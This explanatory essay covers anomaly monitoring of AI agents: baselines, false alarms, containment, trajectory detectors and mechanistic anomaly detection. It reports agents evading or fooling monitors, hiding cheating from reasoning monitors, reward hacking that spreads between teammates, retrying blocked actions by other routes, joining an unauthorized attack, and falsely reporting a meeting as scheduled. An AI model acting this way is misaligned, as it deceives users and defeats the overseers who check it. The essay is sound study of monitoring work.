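| Share of events that are payments | 40% | 100% |
| Typical payment | About $40 | $5,000 |
| Payment network | Stripe, 95% of the time | A rarely used alternative |
| Recipient | Known | New |

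The attack lasts 30 seconds and produces 15 payments. If each event independently had a 40% chance of being a payment, 15 in a row would happen about one time in a million (0.4¹⁵). But real work comes in batches, so an agent told to pay 15 invoices from a new wholesaler could produce the same record, and only the instruction would distinguish the two.

### Four references for normal behavior

A monitor can compare an agent with its own past behavior, with other agents in the same role, with the human users of the same system, or with a set of approved task runs. Each comparison exposes different misconduct and causes different false alarms.

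| Reference | Misconduct it can expose | Legitimate behavior it may flag |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | A sudden change after a hijacking | A new assignment |
| Other agents in the same role | An agent that has misbehaved from the start | The only agent that serves an unusual type of customer |
| Human users | An intruder who takes over an account | Very fast work at all hours |
| Approved runs | Steps that don't fit the task | A correct solution missing from the approved set |

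Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* collecting two to four weeks of data to build a baseline from an agent's own past behavior. That may be too short for some jobs. If a company observes an accounting agent only during the first half of a month, the agent's first month-end work will look abnormal. AWS recommends updating the baseline every week for agents under active development and every month or less often for stable ones. It warns that a monitor still using its launch baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

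As with athletes and cardholders, a baseline that keeps adjusting can also come to treat slowly increasing misconduct as normal. If a hijacked agent reads 3% more customer files each day, it will be reading about 14 times as many after 90 days, although no day looks unusual compared with the day before. Sharif proposes keeping two baselines, one covering about 24 hours and the other about 90 days, and treating a large gap between them as a warning.

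Sharif would also require a signed record whenever developers change an agent's model or code. The record helps an investigator tell an approved upgrade from an unexplained change. It doesn't help when the agent stays the same but its customers' requests change, as when users of a travel-booking agent all try to rebook after an airline strike.

Copies of the same agent are so alike that small differences between them can look extreme, even though having hundreds of copies seems to make agents easier to compare than doctors. Suppose 500 copies of a support agent average 40 tool calls per customer, with a standard deviation of 1. A copy that serves business customers and averages 44 has a z-score of 4, even though it makes only 10% more calls. A flaw in the model can also affect every copy without making any of them an outlier.

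Sharif anticipates that an agent may claim membership of a group with a more permissive baseline, just as a dishonest doctor could choose a specialty where heavy prescribing is normal. The draft therefore requires a recognized authority to sign a list of the group's members, with its purpose and the dates when the list is valid. It also lets companies exchange signed baselines, so that an agent can bring its history to a new employer's system. The authority still has to check that the members do similar work, because a signature proves only who vouched for the group.

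Human users are a poor reference for speed because agents generate, by Sharif's estimate, ten to a thousand times as many events as people. They can also be a poor reference for the type of activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a test that paired an agent with an ordinary program running the same script in the same way. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so rules based only on behavior had to flag both or neither.

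The detector in that study instead looked for programs that both connected to a known language-model service and started a command shell. This identifies agents, so a company can check whether it has authorized them, but not whether an authorized agent is doing what its user wants. Prompt injection can make an agent do things its user didn't ask for, although *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that an agent's actions are by construction the ones its user requested.

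### What happens when an agent crosses the limit

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a monitor with three layers. The first uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second analyzes those sessions and produces a verdict with a written explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls. To use the service, a company has to log the agent's prompts and responses, so the second layer can take the user's request into account.

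The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but may finish after the harm is done. Google's system reports findings to the company's security staff, who decide how to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google's system works alongside a separate one that looks for specific malicious acts, such as connections to known bad addresses.

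A second layer of monitoring can remove most false alarms and still leave more false alarms than correct findings. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100,000 sessions are hijacked. The first layer flags 80% of the hijacked sessions and 2% of the honest ones, which makes 16 hijacked sessions and about 2,000 honest ones. If the second layer confirms 90% of those hijacked sessions and clears 95% of the honest ones, the company receives about 14 correct findings and 100 false alarms, so precision is only about 13%. The second layer also can't catch the four hijacked sessions that the first layer missed, because it never checks them.

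The second layer may make the same mistakes as the first. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested language models on computer logs. The models flagged many harmless actions as possible attacks, and their explanations suggested that unusual names and high volumes of activity were often the reason. The study did not test Google's service, but a company using any such reviewer should check how often it clears sessions that are unusual but harmless.

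The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends monitoring different metrics for agents with different jobs, such as outgoing emails for a support agent and commands executed for a coding agent. If an anomaly exceeds a set severity, software should isolate the agent within minutes. The software first saves a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending work, then blocks all its permissions, and finally notifies other systems so they can switch to a safe fallback. Staff can restore the agent manually, and AWS suggests requiring approval from more than one person.

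The order is sensible because investigators need the evidence and a restarted agent would otherwise have the same permissions. But it makes isolating an agent much easier than restoring it. Under AWS's other guidance, performance anomalies would go to automated investigation, behavioral anomalies to human review, and security-related anomalies to immediate escalation. A company that follows both documents has to classify an anomaly before anyone has investigated it, and a burst of unusual payments could be behavioral or security-related.

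Whether to isolate an agent before investigating depends on the possible losses, which can be compared in the same way as for Medicare's payment suspensions. If a hijacked agent could wire away $200,000 and isolating it by mistake would cost $2,000, isolation does less expected harm when the probability of hijacking is above about 1%, so even an alert from a monitor with 13% precision would justify it. For an agent that writes newsletters and could do $500 of damage, with the same cost of mistaken isolation, the probability would have to be above 80%.

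The monitor in Sharif's draft gives each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. An agent whose behavior varied little during that period can therefore reach 1 after a small change, while a single very unusual day in the baseline can give later misconduct a low score. The monitor also checks sequences of events against rules for known attacks. In the online shop example, it issues an alert that recommends suspending the agent.

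A separate step, *revocation*, tells other organizations to stop trusting the agent and any agents it has created. The draft rightly reserves this for an agent "confirmed as misbehaving", not one that has only been flagged. It doesn't specify how to confirm misbehavior or how a wrongly revoked agent can regain its standing.

### Coding agents that looked like intruders

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security company Sophos, provides some of the first field evidence of what happens when rules written for people are applied to ordinary agents. It covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows computers. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex were writing programs, installing software and operating browsers, and some of this activity set off rules that Sophos had designed to catch intruders.

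Sophos sorted the alerts by the intruder tactic each rule was meant to detect. Some rules block an action, while others silently record it.

| Type of rule | Most common tactics, by share of affected machines |
|---|---|
| Blocking | Access to stored passwords and other credentials, 56.2%; running suspicious commands or programs, 28.8% |
| Silent | Evading detection, 38.5%; communication of the kind used to control a hacked computer, 34.0%; running suspicious commands or programs, 11.1% |

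Sophos does not give the number of machines or the number of agents that set off no rules, so these shares can't show how often an agent causes an alert.

The credential rule that blocked activity most often detects programs that decrypt login data saved by a web browser. In one case, the program was an add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser, and Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign. In a separate case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked the first method, and the agent tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second method, which Sophos also blocked. Intruders often use both methods, and switching after a failure had been a sign of a human attacker.

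Other cases were less clear. Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not determine why. Claude Code listed the credentials stored on a computer after someone launched it with a setting that skips permission requests. Sophos argues that such actions are risky whether a person or an agent performs them, and that some rules should keep flagging them.

These rules test for specific acts, so they are conduct-based in form. But their precision depended on an assumption about peers, namely that hardly any legitimate users did these things. Suppose a rule used to fire on 50 machines a week, 48 of which had intruders. If 10,000 machines now run coding agents and 2% of them set off the rule each week, it fires on 250 machines and its precision falls from 96% to 19%, even though the rule and the number of intruders haven't changed.

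Sophos has already changed one rule, more than five years old, that looked for commands disguised in a way that agents now often use. It expects to adjust other rules to recognize known agents. A blanket exemption would be dangerous because an intruder could then work through the agent. It would be safer to let a particular agent read a particular browser profile with its user's approval and keep blocking all other access.

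### Two detectors trained on approved runs

Researchers have also trained detectors on runs they consider correct. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added weights to a small language model, Qwen3-4B, equal to 1.8% of its parameters, and trained those weights. The detector reads the task and the steps so far, including the agent's reasoning, and labels the run normal or anomalous. For an anomalous run, it also gives the number of the first bad step, so the agent can return to the step before it and try again.

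Liu and colleagues drew their training data from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. They used another model to select 34,436 "golden" runs with sound reasoning, then altered a step in each run and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 usable anomalous runs, which they paired with the originals, making 63,484 runs in total. They reserved a tenth for testing.

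| | TrajAD | The same model before training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| Recall (share of anomalies flagged) | 82.5% | 69.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 81.8% | 70.4% |
| Correctly locating and describing the error | 53.8% | 5.5% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). TrajAD also scored 83.1% on the simulated physical tasks when Liu and colleagues excluded them from training, so it did not just memorize each kind of task.

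TrajAD treats successful runs with unnecessary steps as anomalies, and they make up about a third of its anomalies. Its formal definition counts a run as inefficient if any shorter run would have achieved the same outcome. An agent that checks for a backup before deleting a file would fit that definition whenever the backup turned out to exist. TrajAD's recall therefore partly measures how well it flags successful work.

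A correct run that takes an unusual but equally short route is not anomalous under the definition. But Liu and colleagues did not deliberately include such runs, so the scores don't measure how often TrajAD flags them. The model that chose the golden runs rejected more than 3,000 others, and some of those may have been correct runs with unfamiliar reasoning.

Half of the test runs were anomalous, so precision was much higher than it would be in ordinary use. If TrajAD wrongly flags normal runs at the same rate that it misses anomalous ones, that rate is about 17.5%. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. That might be tolerable when a flag only makes the agent repeat a step, but some steps, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be undone.

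*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a smaller and faster detector, which takes about 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor. One part turns the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other, a recurrent network that processes steps in order, compresses the run into another 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original steps from them.

Training teaches the detector to place each task close to its own run and far from the runs of other tasks, and to rebuild valid runs accurately. In simplified form, it minimizes

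max(0, distance to own run − distance to another run + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error.

A run looks anomalous if it doesn't fit its task or if the detector reconstructs it poorly. Judging a run against its task is better than comparing all runs with a single average, because an unusual run can be normal for an unusual task.

Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good runs. The test set contained 1,000 other good runs and 836 anomalies, which GPT-5 had made by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. Precision was 94% and recall was 91%, so the detector flagged about 5% of the good runs in the test. If anomalies made up 1% of runs, about one flag in six would be correct.

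The good runs came from existing collections of customer-service and tool-use tasks. Some may have been unusual, but Advani did not label or score those separately. The detector did worse on one unusual kind, long runs. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, and it rebuilt long valid runs less accurately. A legitimate agent doing complicated work is therefore more likely to look anomalous. False runs made by inserting steps are also longer than their originals, so the detector may have partly learned to treat length as a sign of an anomaly.

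Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of failed or insecure runs, where its recall was 86% and 92%. Neither collection contained any normal runs, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

False alarms can be very common when researchers do measure them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial records, that flagged 66.7% of harmless records. To test a detector fairly, researchers would need to collect several correct solutions to each task, leave the least common ones out of training and report how many of them the detector flags.

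### Looking for unusual reasons inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how a model produces an output instead of how unusual the output looks. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center introduced the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagined an AI that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, it may appear because a thief has tampered with the cameras. The model would make the same prediction, but for a different reason.

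Checking whether a model used its usual method could spare some actors that an ordinary monitor would flag. Christiano notes that a model can behave normally even on outliers, and it may handle a strange request by its usual method. By the same logic, such a monitor would pass a pain specialist who prescribes a very high dose after the usual medical reasoning, but flag a corrupt doctor who prescribes an average dose for a bribe.

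But legitimate reasons can be rare too. Christiano's proposed test starts with a small number *ε* that is larger than the share of trusted examples with a bad explanation. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted examples might be the full set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diamond stayed safe in 10,000 trusted examples, 9,990 because nobody tried to steal it and ten because a guard stopped a thief. If *ε* is 0.2%, "nobody tried" explains enough of the examples by itself, so the detector flags the next case in which a guard stops a thief. If *ε* is 0.05%, that reason is no longer enough, and the detector accepts the guard's success. But the developers can use the lower value only if they are confident that tampering explains fewer than five of the 10,000 examples,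 which would make it rarer than the legitimate reason they want the detector to accept.

If the trusted examples contain no attempted thefts, lowering *ε* can't help. Christiano acknowledges that the method might then treat a "novel creative solution" with as much suspicion as tampering. He suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with the sensors, their readings have no such common cause. This may separate some good surprises from bad ones, but they are harder to tell apart if the thief also attacks the sensors and the AI has to protect each one separately.

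In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested simpler versions of the idea. They trained "quirky" models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then trained detectors on easy questions that the model answered in its normal way, and tested them on hard questions with either set of names. One detector measured how far the model's internal activity on a new question was from its activity on the training questions, using the Mahalanobis distance, which banks have used on card accounts.

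The table shows AUROC scores, averaged across detectors, for some of the tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case ranks above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

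No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Llama had learned to use the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, so there were anomalies to find, but the detectors still scored poorly there. These are small models from 2023 and 2024 with artificial faults, so the results may not apply to today's much larger systems.

Earlier results had been better, but the first datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, and the detectors could apparently succeed by recognizing the name. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI called the findings discouraging in *mad research update 2* and gave the work a lower priority.

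The experiment includes some mildly unusual but legitimate behavior, since the hard questions answered normally differ from the easy ones used for training. But AUROC compares the hard questions only with one another. Suppose the easy questions score about 1, hard questions answered normally score 5, and hard questions answered by the faulty rule score 8. The AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 3, chosen from the easy questions, would flag every hard question, including those answered normally.

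Some of the hard questions have the same answer under both methods. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.83 on these, slightly better than its 0.79 on questions where the answers differ. It can therefore detect a change in method even when the answer is the same. The approach is meant to do this, but as a result it can also flag a model that reaches a correct answer in an unfamiliar way.

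Christiano suggested that for some purposes it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar case and have people supervise it. An anomaly would then prompt review without settling whether anything was wrong. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had yet turned the central idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work had mostly been deprioritized.

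## When an AI agent's action is correct but new

A monitor of AI agents will often flag correct actions just because its baseline doesn't include them. Such *first-seen* actions are common because agents' work changes quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. As agents move into other fields, much of what they do there will be missing from baselines built on programming.

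An agent's behavior can also change because something around it has changed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four sources of such change: the model, the tools' interfaces, the protocols that connect agents to tools, and reusable packs of skills. A provider can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

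Sometimes an agent finds a better method than the one people use. Suppose a company asks an agent to find duplicate payments among two million invoices. Its clerks have always compared supplier names and invoice amounts. The agent compares bank account numbers instead and finds duplicates filed under different names. To do this, it reads every supplier's bank details in a few minutes, which no clerk has done but a thief might do.

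### When the familiar action is wrong

Repeating what worked before can be a mistake. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small calendar, task-list and email services and changed them without telling the agents that used them. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests". Although the agent received a tool description with the new name, it used "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the call but stored a meeting without participants, and the agent told the user the event was scheduled. An agent without the earlier experience used "guests" and succeeded.

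A monitor that compared each call with past calls would have passed the wrong one and flagged the right one.

Xu and colleagues tested six models. When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time. Agents that had used the current version always succeeded, but those that had used the other version succeeded only 23% of the time. Complete documentation raised that 23% to between 26% and 49%, depending on the type of change. The services accepted outdated calls by design, which made the mistake hard to notice, but Xu and colleagues cite tests in which four of five real interfaces also ignored fields they didn't recognize.

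A company that upgrades its model should therefore expect new behavior and check whether it is better or worse. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and counting how often the outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing. If it changes for 30 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 3%. That figure doesn't show which version is right, but someone can inspect those 30 requests. The method misses changes in an answer's content, so the company has to check those separately.

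The way a company calculates its limit for drift can also cause false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated 17 agents at a financial institution. When they set the limit using a common method, the monitor flagged about 90% of the normally behaving agents in the highest-risk tier. These false alarms were an artifact of sample size, and they disappeared when the limit was set using the same calculation that the monitor would later perform.

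### Judging by resemblance or by result

A reviewer can judge an unprecedented action by what it resembles or by what it achieved, and the two methods can give very different answers. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026.

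The claimed proof resembled a mistake in some ways. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This proof also came as 17 million lines of computer code, without a paper. But Alpöge was a serious number theorist, which counted in its favor. Such signs could help mathematicians decide whether to spend time on the proof, but not whether it was correct.

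Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

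- experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement;
- several proof checkers accepted the proof.

None of these tests depends on whether the method is familiar. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files also finished without errors. His explanation for human readers was then an unfinished draft that still relied on 13 unproved statements, so mathematicians could know that the proof was correct before they had a full explanation of it.

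Even a proof checker can't detect whether the statement it checks is the one someone meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code also allows zero, so the statement it encodes is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A subtler mistake could produce a true but much easier statement, and the checker would accept a proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Xena notes that OpenAI had never claimed it did.

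### Tasks without a proof checker

Most work that agents do has no equivalent of Lean. The table gives some examples.

| Task | What a reviewer can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Write a program | Whether it passes its tests | Whether the tests are correct and complete |
| Schedule a meeting | The event stored in the calendar | Whether the time suits everyone |
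| Pay an invoice | The amount, the recipient and the order | Whether the supplier is honest |
| Answer a complaint | Whether the reply follows company policy | Whether it is fair and tactful |
| Recommend an investment | The arithmetic | Whether the advice is good, which may take years to learn |

Checking the result also takes extra model calls. In the calendar tests, agents that read back what they had stored avoided the failures but made more than twice as many calls. For other tasks, the check comes too late. If an agent sends an email without waiting for approval, a reviewer can conclude that it was a mistake only after the customer has read it. When nobody can undo an action, the reviewer has to judge its likely effect before the agent takes it.

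### A day of 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a day. Of these, 10 are harmful, 1,000 are correct but new, and the rest are routine. The monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions, 50% of the correct but new ones and 0.1% of the routine ones. A second check then keeps 90% of the flags on harmful actions and clears 95% of the others.

| | Actions | Flagged | Still flagged after the second check |
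|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 8 | about 7 |
| Correct but first-seen | 1,000 | 500 | 25 |
| Routine | 98,990 | about 99 | about 5 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 607 | about 37 |
| Precision | | 1.3% | 19% |
| Human review, at 5 minutes each | | 51 hours | 3 hours |

First-seen actions are 1% of the total but 82% of the monitor's flags. Without the second check, the company would need six or seven people working full time to find eight harmful actions. With it, one person could review the remaining flags in a morning. About three of the ten harmful actions go undetected, because the monitor misses two and the second check wrongly clears about one.

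The workload can rise sharply after an upgrade. If 10,000 of the day's actions are first-seen instead of 1,000, the monitor produces about 5,100 flags, which take 425 hours to review. The second check reduces that to about 22 hours, but with precision below 3%.

Many first-seen actions are likely to be of the same kind, because copies of an agent receive the same updates. If the 500 flags on correct actions fall into 60 kinds, a reviewer could examine each kind once. The groups must reflect who authorized the action and whom it affects, or a payment to a thief could be grouped with payments to genuine new suppliers.

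### Permission, reversibility and effect

The second check is meant to distinguish harmful actions from those that are only new. It is based on whether the user authorized the action, whether anyone can undo it and what it will change, not on how common the action is.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system that applies similar tests to a coding agent's actions. In one case, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The system is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. The system lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because version control keeps the earlier versions.

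If a fast filter would block an action, a slower stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead them into a bad decision.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

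The slower stage thus cleared about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct ones, close to the rates in the invented day. The comparison is loose because the sample of dangerous actions is small and the harmless ones were ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, so the system might clear a smaller share of new actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

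If the company in the example used this system alone, it would block about 400 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, a precision of 2%. A block usually just makes the agent retry once in a different way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This makes the low precision tolerable, though it would not be if every block suspended a doctor's income.

People are not necessarily better than automatic checks at judging an agent's actions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

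Anthropic was testing its own product, and dedicated reviewers would probably do better than these testers, who were busy with other work. But the result still gives companies reason to doubt that a reviewer would find eight harmful actions among 607 flags.

The company could also require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In the study of 998,481 tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same were true of first-seen actions, only about eight of the 1,000 would need approval. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened outside them. An action can also do harm without changing any data. For example, if an agent shows a customer's medical record to a stranger, restoring a backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

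### When the peers are wrong together

Monitoring agents by comparing them with one another relies on most of them behaving well. This is less safe to assume for agents than for doctors, because many agents are copies of one model and can read one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code tailored to the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the test. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

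Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An honest agent can therefore be the outlier. In a team of 16, one agent might report the faulty test while the other 15 cheat. If a monitor scores each agent 1 for reporting a fault and 0 otherwise, the honest agent's z-score is 3.75, the highest possible in a group of 16, and each cheating agent's is −0.25. A limit of three standard deviations would flag only the honest agent.

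Cheating can also become normal before anyone adjusts the baseline. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% three rounds later. A monitor that flagged only behavior seen in fewer than 5% of agents would have ignored the cheat throughout. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

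Correctly identifying a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. An honest agent's warning worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came afterward. A company should therefore warn other agents as soon as it confirms a problem. It could also remove the bad work from the shared record, though nobody has tested whether that helps.

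All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models may also rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Misbehavior can also spread outside such experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were communicating without permission joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether joining was unusual depends on the peer group, because most of these 1,200 agents joined, but Redwood Research reports that the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents.

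A monitor needs to compare a group with something that does not share the group's fault. It could compare a team with agents that worked alone on the same problem. In these experiments, checking the code against the rule in the instructions would have been even simpler.

### How agents differ from doctors

False alarms about agents are often easier to investigate than false alarms about doctors. Liu and colleagues designed their detector to stop an agent before its next step, whereas a doctor's patients still need treatment during an inquiry. Investigators can also read the agent's full log, if the company kept one, and repeat the task in a test system without real customers. One finding can apply to every copy of the agent, but each doctor flagged in the search for another Shipman needed a separate inquiry.

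Replaying a task has limits, however. An agent may take a different path each time, as Narayanan and Nagaraj point out. If it does something harmful in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replays is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reaching 95% takes about 300 replays. The log may not contain the reason for an action, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behavior.

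Pausing an agent can also hurt the people who rely on it. If an agent orders medicine for a clinic, a long pause may do as much harm as a blocked delivery to a pharmacy.

The greatest difference is speed. A corrupt doctor can see a limited number of patients a day, but a faulty update can reach every copy of an agent at once. If 10,000 copies each take 20 actions an hour and an update makes one action in 1,000 harmful, they would take 200 harmful actions in the first hour. A company could reduce that to about two by updating only 1% of the copies first. It would also keep the other 99% as a peer group without the new fault, which it would lose by updating every copy at once.

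### Would penalties teach agents to conform?

Developers train many agents by rewarding success, and they could subtract a penalty whenever a monitor flags an action. The average reward would then be

chance of success − penalty × chance of a flag.

Suppose the usual method succeeds 70% of the time and is almost never flagged, while a new method succeeds 90% of the time but is flagged in half of its uses. If each success adds 1 to the reward and each flag subtracts 0.5, the usual method averages about 0.70 and the new one averages 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so training would favor the usual method even though it succeeds less often. If the penalty applied only after an investigation confirmed harm, a harmless new method would keep its full 0.90.

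The prediction that penalizing anomaly flags makes agents avoid correct but unusual methods comes from arithmetic, and no direct evidence tests it. Doctors who turn away pain patients to avoid scrutiny are a possible human parallel, but they know about the monitoring and fear for their careers. The calendar agents repeated familiar calls without any such penalty, so an agent sticking to old methods would not prove that a monitor caused it.

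The nearest evidence is about models that conceal cheating. Vaid summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating from a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, strongly trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can learn to conceal cheating even when training penalizes only their final actions, and that the concealment carries over to new tasks.

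An agent trained against an anomaly monitor might similarly learn to break an unusual action into steps that each look ordinary. That would hide good new methods as well as bad ones, and investigators would lose a useful signal. Keeping unconfirmed flags out of training is therefore a sensible precaution, but training on confirmed flags could still teach agents to hide what they do. The agents in Baker and colleagues' experiment learned to hide behavior that really was forbidden.

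### Harm that nobody foresaw

The best argument for anomaly monitoring is that nobody can write a rule against every kind of harm in advance. Anthropic's system has more than 20 rules for blocking actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't list every standing permission that is too dangerous to leave in force. Mortality alerts helped expose the failings at Stafford Hospital in England even though the charts contained no description of bad emergency care. The alerts detected too many deaths, and people then investigated why.

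AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* makes a similar case for agents. A support agent might refer slightly more customers to human staff each week without crossing a fixed limit. A monitor that follows the trend could reveal the problem before customers complain.

In a June 2026 progress report, METR found that companies' deployed monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior by agents, though the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool some of them. The finding covers monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how much of that behavior an anomaly monitor would have caught.

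Comparison with the past could reveal the calendar failure when other checks would miss it. No sensible rule forbids events without participants, and every agent reports success. But suppose that 5% of new events normally have no participants, because people also use the calendar for private reminders, and that the share jumps to 60% after the field's name changes. Among the first 50 events after the change, about 30 would have no participants, instead of the usual two or three.

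A reviewer who checks each action for permission, reversibility and effect might clear it, since the user asked for the event, anyone can correct it, and one missing guest list does little damage. Reviewers should therefore look for a pattern across the flags before clearing them one by one. AWS recommends comparing when anomalies occur with when updates were made, which in this case would lead an investigator to the renamed field.
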